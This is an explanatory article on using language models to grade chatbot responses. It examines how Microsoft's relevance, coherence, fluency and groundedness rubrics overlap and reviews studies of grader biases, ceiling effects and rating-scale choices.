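Microsoft defines coherence as the logical and orderly presentation of ideas, so that a reader can follow the writer's train of thought. The definition also requires a coherent response to address the question directly, with clear connections between sentences and paragraphs. The grader sees the query and the response. In paraphrase, the levels are:

1. Incoherent: disjointed words or phrases that form no meaningful sentences and have no logical connection to the question.
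2. Poorly coherent: fragmented sentences with some relevant keywords, little connection to the question and no clear structure.
3. Partially coherent: a partial answer to the question, with unclear or abrupt links between sentences and perhaps ideas out of order.
4. Coherent: an effective answer in a logical order, with clear connections and suitable transitions.
5. Highly coherent: a thorough answer with sophisticated organization and excellent use of transitional phrases.

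Every level of the coherence scale refers to the question, so coherence overlaps with relevance throughout. Suppose someone asks the pool's chatbot about booking and gets a well-organized history of the building. This response is clearly a 1 for relevance. Its organization suggests a 4 or 5 for coherence, but both of those levels require an answer to the question. The lower levels don't fit either, because its sentences are whole and its ideas are in order. The word "thoroughly" in the top level also makes completeness part of coherence, although the relevance score already counts it.

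Coherence also overlaps with fluency. Levels 1 and 2 of both scales describe broken sentences, and Microsoft's definition of fluency explicitly includes coherence. One defect can therefore lower two scores, and sometimes all three. An average of the three counts such a defect more than once, and a response that does well on all three hasn't passed three independent tests. This overlap is in the definitions themselves. The next section discusses whether graders keep the criteria separate in practice.

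The emphasis on transitions also makes short answers hard to score. A one-sentence response has no connections between sentences to judge and can hardly show sophisticated organization, so the grader has to decide whether to mark it down for lacking these or score only what is there.

### The older star prompts

The definitions used to be narrower. Microsoft's *Evaluation and monitoring metrics for generative AI* contains the prompts as they stood in 2024, when the grader gave each response one to five stars. The table compares those prompts with the current rubrics.

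| Criterion | Star prompt: inputs and definition | Current rubric: inputs and definition |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Query, source text and response; whether the response covers all and only the important aspects of the question | Query and response; whether the response is on topic, accurate and complete, with extra credit for insight |
| Coherence | Query and response; whether the sentences fit together and sound natural as a whole | Query and response; whether the ideas are in logical order and directly address the question |
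| Fluency | Query and response; whether the individual sentences are well written and grammatical | Response only; grammar, vocabulary range, sentence complexity, coherence and readability |

The older definitions separate the two scales more clearly, with fluency covering single sentences and coherence covering how they combine. They also resemble those in SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries. Results on SummEval therefore apply better to the star prompts than to the current rubrics, even though the scale names are the same.

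The change reversed part of the relevance scoring. Under the old rubric, a response was supposed to cover "only" the important aspects, so extra material counted against it. Now, relevant extra material can raise a 4 to a 5. Microsoft also removed the source text from the inputs, and the current rubric's phrase about "provided information" may be left over from when the grader received that text.

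The star prompts had a serious weakness of their own because they hardly described the levels. On the relevance scale, a response could completely lack relevance, mostly lack it, be partially relevant, be mostly relevant or have perfect relevance. The coherence and fluency scales used the same five phrases with a different noun. A developer who got an average of 3.4 had little idea what it meant. With the current rubrics, a developer can at least look up what a 3 stands for and disagree with it.

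In the older .NET prompt for coherence, Microsoft made up for this by including one scored answer for each star rating. The three-star answer gives two benefits of exercise and adds "Trees are green." The one-star answer to a question about indoor activities is "I like pizza. The sun is shining." Both sentences are grammatical, but they have no connection to the question or to each other, so the answer is a good example of incoherence. The current level 1 describes words that don't form sentences, so it fits this answer less well.

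Microsoft had a separate relevance prompt for conversations in which the chatbot worked from retrieved documents. The grader wrote its own reference answer from the documents, then scored the response against it. If the search had found no relevant documents, so that the grader couldn't write a reference answer, Microsoft told it to give a 5. A chatbot whose search kept failing could therefore have had a high average relevance score.

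The old meanings remained in use alongside the new ones. In June 2025, GitHub (2025), a software-hosting site that Microsoft owns, added fluency and coherence scores to its tools for testing models. It described fluency as correct grammar, syntax and vocabulary, and coherence as text that flows smoothly and reads like human language. Scores from different tools, or from the same tool in different years, may therefore measure different things under one name. A team that moved from the star prompts to the current rubrics might see its fluency average fall with no change in its chatbot, because plain, correct answers could get five stars under the old prompts. To compare results from before and after the switch, the team has to regrade the old responses with the new prompt.

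### Microsoft's Marie Curie example

Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators* includes a worked example that shows how these definitions can go wrong. The query is "Where was Marie Curie born?" and the response is "According to wikipedia, Marie Curie was not born in Paris but in Warsaw." The example also supplies a reference answer, which states that she was born in Warsaw, and a short source text for the groundedness score. Microsoft prints these results, with a pass threshold of 3:

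| Criterion | Score | Result | Grader's reason, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | Pass | The response never explicitly states that she was born in Warsaw and only rules out Paris |
| Coherence | 2 | Fail | The response has no clear structure, is difficult to follow and doesn't answer directly |
| Fluency | 3 | Pass | The grammar is correct, but the sentence lacks complexity and variety |
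| Groundedness | 3 | Pass | Warsaw is correct, but the mention of Paris is irrelevant and misleading |

The reason given for the relevance score is false, since the response does name Warsaw as her birthplace. F1, a much cruder measure in the same example, gets this right. It counts the words the response shares with the reference answer, doubles the count and divides by the total number of words in both. The response has 13 words and the reference has 6, all of which appear in the response, so F1 is 2 × 6 / (13 + 6) = 0.63. The score is well below 1 only because the response has words the reference lacks.

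The coherence score is partly defensible. It is odd to deny Paris when nobody had mentioned it, and a strict human rater might take off a point for that. But the scale describes a 2 in terms of fragmented sentences that are difficult to understand, and this answer is one complete sentence that is easy to follow.

In Microsoft's second example, the user asks whether Marie Curie was born in Paris, and the response "No, Marie Curie is born in Warsaw" gets a 4 for coherence, a comfortable pass. The first response contains nearly the same information but scores two points lower and fails. The difference in the questions explains some of the gap, because only the second user brought up Paris, but two points is a lot for that difference.

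The grader gives the second response a 3 for fluency. It describes the response as clear and grammatically correct but again marks it down for lacking complexity and variety. The sentence does contain one error, since English requires "was born", and the grader missed it.

One page of examples can't show how often this happens, and Microsoft doesn't name the model that did the grading. In its 2026 documentation, Microsoft warns that coherence and fluency scores may be less reliable for responses under about 20 tokens, and both responses here are probably shorter than that. Many useful chatbot replies are too, so a developer should report their coherence and fluency scores separately or leave them out of the averages. Microsoft also says the two evaluators currently support only English.

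### Groundedness

A grader can check facts properly only if it has something to check them against. Azure has a separate score, groundedness, that measures whether a response agrees with supplied sources. It is mainly used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. The developer gives the grader the retrieved documents along with the response. In the swimming pool example, the document would be the web page with the opening hours, and the grader could then see that 8 o'clock is wrong.

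For question answering, Microsoft's groundedness levels are, in paraphrase:

1. The response is unrelated to the question or the sources.
2. The response is on the general topic but doesn't answer the question.
3. The response tries to answer but includes incorrect information that the sources don't support.
4. The response is correct but incomplete.
5. The response is correct and complete, with nothing extraneous.

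With a pass threshold of 3, a response that contains incorrect information passes. Developers use this score to catch invented facts, so a threshold of 4 is safer. The levels for summaries are different, but 4 is safer there too. A summary that contradicts its source gets a 2, while one that adds unsupported details gets a 3 and would pass with a threshold of 3.

In the Marie Curie example, the source text states only that she was a chemist and a French scientist, born on 7 November 1867. It doesn't give her birthplace, so the response's statement about Warsaw is true but ungrounded. The grader nevertheless marked Warsaw as correct, presumably based on its training data, criticized the mention of Paris instead, and gave the response a passing score of 3.

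Adding a detail to a response can also raise its relevance score while lowering its groundedness score. For example, a remark about authentic dining can earn a response about the Italian restaurant an extra point for relevance, but it should lower the groundedness score if the restaurant's website contains nothing of the kind. When relevance rises and groundedness falls after a change to a chatbot, unsupported elaboration is a likely cause.

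A grounded response can still be false. If the pool's web page is out of date, a chatbot that repeats it faithfully deserves a 5. The groundedness score also can't show when a response leaves out a fact that was missing from the retrieved documents. To catch such omissions, Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* recommends a separate score, response completeness, which compares the response with a reference answer. Microsoft also offers Groundedness Pro, a stricter version of groundedness that returns only true or false and runs on Microsoft's own model.

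### Which criteria suit which use

For systems that answer from retrieved documents, Microsoft recommends combining relevance and groundedness with a score for the search itself and checks for harmful content. This is sensible, because relevance alone can't detect a wrong opening time and groundedness alone may not detect an unhelpful search result. When there are no sources to check against, Microsoft recommends relevance as a measure of overall quality. That is reasonable for general-knowledge questions, where the grader may know the answer, but much less so for questions about a particular company.

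Coherence suits longer texts where the order of ideas matters, such as summaries, reports and explanations. Microsoft recommends both coherence and fluency for business writing, including meeting notes, marketing material and emails. It describes them as measures of writing quality "independent of factual correctness", so a well-written but inaccurate meeting summary could get full marks on both.

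For translation, Microsoft suggests using fluency and coherence together with BLEU and METEOR, which both measure word overlap. The overlap measures are essential because a grader given only the translation can't detect a fluent mistranslation. The fluency and coherence evaluators support only English, so the suggestion works only for translation into English.

Fluency is the least useful of the three for a typical customer-service chatbot, because the chatbot seldom makes grammatical mistakes and its developer usually wants simple sentences, which score lower on the rubric. The developer can leave the score out or write a custom evaluator. Microsoft encourages custom evaluators and advises developers to start from its open-source prompts and change the definitions and levels. For a plain-language service, level 5 could require correct grammar and sentences that a general reader understands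 the first time, rather than sophisticated vocabulary.

The examples in a custom prompt need as much care as the definitions. In Microsoft's *RELEVANCE*, a project for grading marketing text, the old star prompt includes five example advertisements for a coffee company. The one-star advertisement is a single sentence. Each of the others repeats the previous one in full and adds to it, up to a five-star version with several paragraphs and links. The requests also become more detailed, but the most obvious pattern is that longer advertisements get more stars.

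In the project's test, the grader gave five stars to an advertisement much like the five-star example. It gave one star to a several-paragraph advertisement for coffee with pizza in it, so length alone didn't determine the score. But almost any grader could tell those two apart. A better set of examples would include a long advertisement that deserves one star and a short one that deserves five.

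## Whether the three criteria are measured separately

Azure's definitions of relevance, coherence and fluency overlap, so even a grader that followed them exactly would tend to give correlated scores. Real graders may increase the correlation, for example by lowering the coherence score for a spelling mistake.

There are two ways to test whether GPT-4 measures the three criteria separately. The first is to damage one quality of a text and see which scores fall. Misspelling a few words, for example, should lower the fluency score but not the relevance score. The second is to score many texts and measure how strongly the scores for different criteria correlate. Good texts are often good in several ways, so the correlation needn't be zero, but it shouldn't be much higher than for careful human ratings of the same texts. Psychologists call this separation discriminant validity. Comparing each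 score with human ratings of the same criterion doesn't test for it, because a grader that gives its overall impression of a text as all three scores can still agree with people fairly well on each.

### Damaging one quality at a time

Hu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for one SummEval criterion could match human ratings of a different criterion better than ratings of the same one. They then ran a large test using deliberately damaged texts. They read about 300 papers and defined 11 criteria, arranged as a tree. Overall quality is at the top and splits into readability (how well written the text is) and adequacy (whether its content matches what the task requires from the source). Fluency and coherence are parts of readability, so damage to either should lower the scores for that criterion, readability and overall quality, but no others.

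They then took 1,000 good texts, which were summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables, and made 18 damaged versions of each, mostly with GPT-4's help. One of the texts summarizes a chat in three sentences. Josh wants a tablet but can't choose a brand, Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple, and Josh will call Brian after work to talk about it. The damage included:

- Spelling: "Josh wantts to buy a tablet."
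- Sentence order: the phone call "to talk about it" comes first, before any mention of a tablet.
- Deletion: the sentence about the phone call is missing.
- Contradiction: Brian now recommends Apple.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a small open model trained for grading, scored the texts from 1 to 5 on one criterion at a time. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell. The last column shows how far GPT-4's scores for overall quality fell. All of this damage should lower those scores.

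| Damage | Should lower | Fluency | Coherence | Adequacy | Overall | Overall (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Fluency | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| Sentences reordered | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Wrong connectives | Coherence | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Sentence deleted | Adequacy | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Facts contradicted | Adequacy | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.09 | 3.54 |

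Damaging coherence hardly changed GPT-3.5's scores, but contradicting the source lowered every score by at least 2.5 points. The grammaticality score fell by 2.78, although the altered sentences were still grammatical.

GPT-4, which scored a fifth of the texts, was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. It was especially prone to lowering scores on unrelated criteria when a text had bad grammar or contradictions. Hu and colleagues show the size of these unintended changes only in charts, but their figures for overall quality give some idea of which errors GPT-4 penalized most. Spelling mistakes lowered the overall score about twelve times as much as putting sentences in the wrong order. Prometheus did worst and barely distinguished the criteria.

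The graders may have reacted weakly to reordered sentences partly because they scored each version alone, and a three-sentence summary can be acceptable in more than one order. Forty human raters, who checked the damage on a sample of four texts, saw the damaged and original versions side by side. When they were given detailed definitions, their majority verdicts matched expectations in 94% of cases. Scoring each version alone doesn't explain the contradiction result, though, because a grader can tell that a false sentence is grammatical without seeing the original.

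The contradictions could affect fluency scores only because the prompt included the source text for every criterion. Azure's fluency grader receives just the response, so a contradiction can't lower its score unless the model can detect the error without the source. Leaving out inputs that a criterion doesn't need is a simple way to keep its scores separate from the others. Spelling mistakes can still affect every score, because they are in the response, which every grader receives.

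### More detailed definitions

Hu and colleagues also tried five versions of each definition, from the criterion's name alone to a full description of five levels, much like Azure's. More detail made the intended falls somewhat larger and the scores on different criteria less alike, but the unintended falls changed erratically. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same with all five versions. The graders still penalized bad grammar and contradictions when the prompt named no criterion, so these penalties seem to come from a default standard of quality that the definition doesn't replace. Detail helped human raters much more, raising their match with expectations from 77% with the name alone to 94%.

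Telling the grader to consider only the stated criterion brought small, unstable gains. So did having it list errors first, check its own evaluation or read the definitions of the other criteria.

The definition did make a difference for unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination". This suggests that anyone who rewrites Azure's fluency scale to reward plain language would benefit from renaming it too, since "plain wording" has less of an established meaning for the grader to fall back on than "fluency" does. Detailed definitions are still worth writing because people need them and, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), they tend to make scores steadier when the prompt is reworded.

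### Tests on newer graders

All three of these graders are obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on current ones, though research from 2026 covers parts of it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven graders with small edits that changed either the quality being judged or only the style. Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict. With the graders set to be about equally steady, they scored 0.945 for ignoring style edits but 0.319 for responding to edits that changed the quality. They usually detected when a claim had become broader, but mostly failed to detect when it had become more definite.

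*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) changed the criterion instead of the text. It reversed the meaning of the rubric for 1,000 health conversations, so that responses that had passed should now fail, and vice versa. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for responses by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for responses by Meta's Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. But bad reversals would have to be very common to explain most of the verdicts that didn't flip.

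Both studies' results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that graders keep scoring general quality when told to score something narrower. The results also make it risky to assume that newer models have solved the problem, although neither study measures fluency or coherence on Azure's scales.

### Scoring several criteria in one call

Azure grades each criterion in a separate call. A developer who writes a custom prompt may prefer to ask for all three scores in one call because it is cheaper. The risk is that a low first score makes a low second score more likely, since a language model generates each score based partly on the ones before it.

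Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score SummEval's summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores. GPT-4 was in effect giving the same score twice, because consistency (whether the article supports the summary) has little to do with coherence (how well the summary's sentences fit together).

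Some of the gap has other causes. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Random error in the human ratings weakens it too. But correcting for that error, using the experts' final agreement of 0.71 as their reliability, raises the correlation only from 0.315 to about 0.44. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores on different criteria correlated too strongly even when it scored them one at a time, so separate calls wouldn't have removed the whole gap.

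In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues tested the effect of order alone by moving coherence from first to last place in the output and measuring how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with the experts' (Kendall's tau).

| Position of coherence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.368 |

The loss is small, at most about a tenth of the agreement. It may not matter much for ranking systems, but it matters more to someone who wants to know why a response scored badly, because three scores that duplicate each other don't show the reason.

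Newer models are still influenced by scores in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, told graders that a text was a revision and gave a made-up score for the previous attempt, always below the pass mark of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Although the texts were unchanged, the average score fell by 0.41 points with GPT-4.1 and by 0.71 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the share of passes fell by 14 and 22 percentage points respectively. Scores from two of the eight models, both from the Llama family, hardly changed. In a follow-up test, neither a warning to disregard the information nor a request for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. The made-up score was an earlier grade for the same piece of work, so this isn't direct evidence that scores carry over between criteria, but it makes the mechanism more plausible in current models.

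The most direct recent evidence is in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which tested 12 models, including several versions of Claude, on student essays. Scoring each part of the rubric in its own call halved the excess correlation between the parts. Rao and Callison-Burch note that separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria but raise the cost by far less. If the three scores are meant to be read separately, separate calls are worth the extra cost, and no call should contain the score from another.

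### Whether people keep the criteria apart

All these comparisons assume that human raters know what fluency and coherence are. Howcroft and colleagues (2020) reviewed twenty years of human evaluations of computer-generated text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found researchers had defined the same criteria inconsistently or not at all, and had given raters vague instructions.

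Hu and colleagues collected definitions of these criteria from other papers. One defines fluency only as grammatical correctness. Another also includes how easy the text is to read and understand, which Hu and colleagues would call readability. One definition of coherence is whether the sentences flow together "logically and aesthetically", and another is whether they fit together and "sound natural". A stiff but well-argued paragraph could do well on logic but badly on aesthetics and sounding natural.

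Papers that use the same collection can still define a criterion differently. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the instructions that three papers gave to model graders for assessing fluency in SummEval. The experts had judged individual sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. One paper used three levels based on errors in grammar, spelling and word choice. Another kept the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. The third gave no definition and asked, among other things, which of two summaries was more fluent "relative to the passage", although SummEval defines fluency without reference to the passage. All three compared their results with the same human scores.

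A GPT-4 grader may have learned to confuse relevance, coherence and fluency from human writing, where people use these words loosely. Some human raters, probably including SummEval's crowd workers, also let a general impression influence individual scores, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Sunkavalli's results support this reply. The original plan was to compare the graders with trained human raters who had scored a different set of essays, and there the graders' halo effect appeared at least as strong as the human raters'. On the same essays with the same rubric, no grader showed a stronger halo effect than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli treats the question as open because the answer depended on which comparison was used.

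Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, though. Hu and colleagues' raters separated the criteria well once they had detailed definitions, but GPT-3.5 mostly didn't. It also matters which people the grader is compared with. A grader that separates the criteria only as well as a hurried crowd worker is not much use to a developer who needs to know whether to fix the facts or the prose.

### Critiques from measurement theory

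Chehbouni and colleagues make a broader case against model grading, using ideas that social scientists developed for measuring abstract things such as democracy. On this view, a measurement has four levels. For Azure's fluency score, they would be:

1. The loose everyday idea of good writing.
2. The definition that Microsoft chose.
3. The procedure, meaning the prompt, the grader and its settings.
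4. The scores.

A score is valid if it reflects the definition at the second level. Most research on model graders tests only whether the scores correlate with human ones, which is weak support if the human ratings are unclear. Microsoft describes fluency in two different ways, so a grader could follow the prompt perfectly and still not measure the correctness described in the comments for developers.

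Their position paper draws on other people's experiments, and many of its objections apply equally to human raters. This doesn't justify any particular score, but it means that replacing the model grader with people won't automatically fix the score. *LLJ Cards* (2026) uses the same theory more constructively, offering guiding questions for people who use model graders.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, offer measurements. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a test in which a model grader compares chatbots' answers to 500 difficult queries. Four graders scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. The researchers then tried to predict each overall verdict from the five scores:

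overall = b_0 + b_1 × correctness + b_2 × completeness + b_3 × safety + b_4 × conciseness + b_5 × style + error

If the verdict follows from the criteria, a formula that predicts it from them should have little error. Even a more flexible version of the formula left 26% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 and about 90% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning off.

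The second result is less serious than it looks because the prompt told the graders to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject. A grader that did so might give correctness more weight in maths and style more weight in fiction. The formula uses the same weights for all questions, so these differences would appear as unexplained variation.

The high correlations are harder to dismiss, but they come from scoring all the criteria in one output, which makes the score for one criterion more likely to influence the others. Feuer and colleagues reply that scoring the criteria separately changed the scores a lot but left the ranking of the chatbots intact. This shows that the ranking is robust, but not that the criteria still correlated above 0.93 on individual answers.

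An earlier paper by Feuer and other co-authors, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), does use individual judgments, 12,000 of them by GPT-4o. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could explain many correlations. In this case, correctness, completeness and style depended mainly on the same hidden variable, with weights of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, while conciseness had a weight of −0.10 on it. GPT-4o could therefore score some criteria separately, but not correctness and style. This is worrying for Azure users because those two correspond roughly to relevance and fluency.

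Repeated runs won't reveal this kind of confusion. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes graders whose scores were almost perfectly repeatable but depended heavily on the order in which two responses appeared.

### When nearly every response gets the same score

A score can also fail to separate systems because they all score near the top, which is called a ceiling effect. Hu and colleagues' undamaged texts averaged around 5 on every criterion, even with GPT-3.5 as the grader. The experts' fluency scores in SummEval are also mostly near the top, although its systems are years older than today's chatbots. A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 ratings on a scale of 1 to 100, and most fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers such as 90.

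Suppose one chatbot gets a 5 for fluency on 60% of its responses and a 4 on the rest, and another gets a 5 on half and a 4 on the rest. Their averages are 4.6 and 4.5. With 100 responses each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance. Grading several hundred more responses would show whether the difference is real. But if both chatbots get a 5 almost every time, no number of responses will show which writes better, because the scale has no higher score.

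Plain, correct sentences may bunch at 3 instead of 5 on Azure's fluency scale, but bunching at either score makes good writers hard to tell apart. Pairwise grading is more promising for finding the better of two good writers. The fluency score is still useful for detecting faults. A sudden rise in responses that score 1 or 2 probably means that something has broken, such as the chatbot's output being cut off or its language settings changing.

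Bunched scores can also make a grader look better at separating criteria than it is. If 97 out of 100 responses get a 5 for fluency, the fluency scores vary too little to correlate much with anything, so a correlation of 0.05 with relevance is not evidence that the grader judges the two separately.

### A small check

To test a grader, a developer can collect about 100 responses that vary in quality, including some from a weaker model if the usual ones are too similar. Two people score them on all three criteria, finishing one criterion before starting the next, and the grader scores them twice in separate calls. Before calculating anything else, the developer can count how many responses got each score. If almost all of them got the same score on one criterion, the sample needs more variety.

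The next step is to correlate one person's relevance scores with the other person's fluency scores, and likewise for the other pairs. Using two people keeps one person's general impression from inflating the result. The grader's two runs can be paired in the same way. Human scores contain more random error than the grader's, which lowers their correlations, so a fair comparison has to correct for it:

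corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Reliability here is the correlation between the two people's scores, or between the scores from the grader's two runs, on the same criterion. In this made-up example, it is 0.6 for people and 0.9 for the grader on every criterion.

| Pair of criteria | People, observed | People, corrected | Grader, observed | Grader, corrected |
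|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and coherence | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Relevance and fluency | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The grader's observed correlations are much higher than the human ones in every row, but after the correction the first two are close to the human values. The criteria in those two rows overlap for people too, at least as Azure defines them. The problem is relevance and fluency, which are strongly correlated in the grader's scores but only weakly in the human ones. With 100 responses, the 95% interval for the grader's observed 0.55 is roughly 0.40 to 0.67, and for the human 0.15 it is about −0.05 to 0.34, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

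To find out why the scores are linked, a developer can add a few spelling mistakes to each of 20 good responses, without changing the meaning, and have the grader score both versions for relevance. If the misspelled versions score a point lower on average, the grader is letting spelling affect its relevance scores. Correcting the spelling of all responses before grading relevance would then remove that effect. If the scores don't change, the developer can try the same test with simpler vocabulary or shorter sentences.

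## Choosing the rating scale

Azure's evaluators score responses in whole numbers from 1 to 5 and describe every level. A developer who writes a custom prompt can change the number of points, describe only the two ends of the scale, or allow fractions. The developer can also replace the scale with a pass/fail judgment or a list of yes/no questions.

### Scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three scales on 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks were SummEval, MT-Bench and four others, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, the soundness of moral decisions and the truth of answers (TruthfulQA). Twelve graduate students scored every item on all three scales, in sessions about a week or more apart. Six language models also scored every item on all three scales. They were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash,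 and one model each from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the graders' scores separately. They then calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two averages, using the version that counts a difference in strictness as error.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
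| All 150, GPT-4o as the only grader | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the closest of the six to ordinary chatbot use, 0–10 did better.

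Agreement on summaries and chatbot answers was much weaker than the pooled ICC of 0.853 suggests. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items, so it is higher when the items differ more. Suppose that the error variance is 0.25 on every task. If the real quality of summaries has a variance of 0.35, their ICC is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25) = 0.58. Sentence pairs range from unrelated to nearly identical, so their real variance might be 2.5, which gives an ICC of 2.5 / 2.75 = 0.91. If both tasks have the same average score, an equal mixture of them has a real variance of 1.425 and an ICC of 1.425 / 1.675 = 0.85, well above the 0.58 for summaries alone.

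For the same reason, a low ICC doesn't have to mean large errors. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between students and graders was about 0.4 points on MT-Bench and 0.65 on toxicity, although the ICC was far lower on MT-Bench. But similar items can't fully explain the low ICC, because the students did tell the items apart. The reliability of the students' average score was 0.93 on SummEval and 0.90 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.57 and 0.63 for the graders' average. Averaging six students instead of twelve would still have given reliabilities of about 0.87 and 0.82.

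Twenty-five items per benchmark is too few to choose a scale for a particular task. A rough 95% interval for the 0.517 on MT-Bench runs from 0.15 to 0.75, so the advantage of 0–10 there could easily be due to chance. The pooled differences between scales are also small. When Li, Zhao and colleagues reran Gemini on the 0–100 scale, its agreement with the students was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1, a larger difference than the pooled gap between the best and worst scales. However, the 0–5 scale came first or within 0.01 of first in each of eight such tests, with two graders at four temperatures.

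The study allowed fractional scores on all three scales, so a grader could give a 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, while Azure's graders have only five possible scores. The study therefore compared scales with different ranges, not different numbers of levels. Most of its prompts also didn't describe the levels. The SummEval prompt defined only 0 as the lowest score and 5 as the highest. The results make a short scale a reasonable default, but they don't show that five whole numbers are the best choice for relevance or fluency.

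### Crowding onto a few values

A longer scale can add detail only if the grader uses the extra values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 queries from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same query tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores. In 99% of cases, the top-scoring response tied with at least one other, so the choice between them was random.

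GPT-5 could often tell the tied responses apart when it saw them together. On 7,000 pairs, switching from separate scores to a direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4%. Agreement with the reference, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. (About 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier for both methods.)

A moderately longer scale does break some ties. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 graders score pairs of responses separately, on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. GPT-4 had already picked the better response in each pair. These are the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

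| Scale | Better response scored higher | Tie | Better response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale removed about a third of the ties, mostly replacing them with right orderings. All 12 graders had fewer ties, more right orderings and more wrong ones, but for five of them the wrong orderings increased more than the right ones. A scale can help to rank responses and still put the scores further from human ones, so these results don't contradict the poor result for 0–10 in the earlier study. Weighting each rating by its probability, as G-Eval does, also breaks ties, and it works with a five-point scale.

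Graders differ in how much of the rating scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3 models gave solutions to maths problems scores near 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the range. A pass threshold that suits one grader may therefore pass nearly every answer when another grader is used.

Scores can also crowd towards the middle. On essays from a Brazilian exam, Sunkavalli found that AI graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. This compression was clear in two of four other sets of essays, absent in one and reversed in another. A correction worked out on one scale may not suit another.

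### The order and labels of the levels

The numbers in a rubric are only names for its levels, so relabelling or reordering the levels shouldn't change any scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five graders on four collections of responses. They started from a prompt that listed levels 1 to 5 in ascending order, then changed the order or the labels but not the descriptions. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's scores that changed, as a range across the four collections.

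| Change to the prompt | Scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Levels in descending order | 20–24% |
| Levels in random order | 19–28% |
| Letters E to A instead of numbers | 18–20% |
| Roman numerals | 16–23% |

Most changes were small. On the largest collection, descending order changed 23.6% of the scores, by 1.2 points on average. The correlation with human ratings was 0.57 in ascending order and 0.58 in descending order. The order therefore matters little for ranking systems, but it can decide whether a response near the threshold passes. Small models were less stable, and one with 8 billion parameters changed 46% of its scores on the same test.

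Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unusual formats, such as descending order or letter grades, because these sometimes raised agreement with human ratings. The gains were small and varied with the grader, so the recommendation is weak. Their research began when they added one example of a 4-point response to the grading prompt for a financial chatbot, and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. This warning is more useful than the recommendation, because Azure's relevance prompt contains ten examples, and editing any of them could have the same effect.

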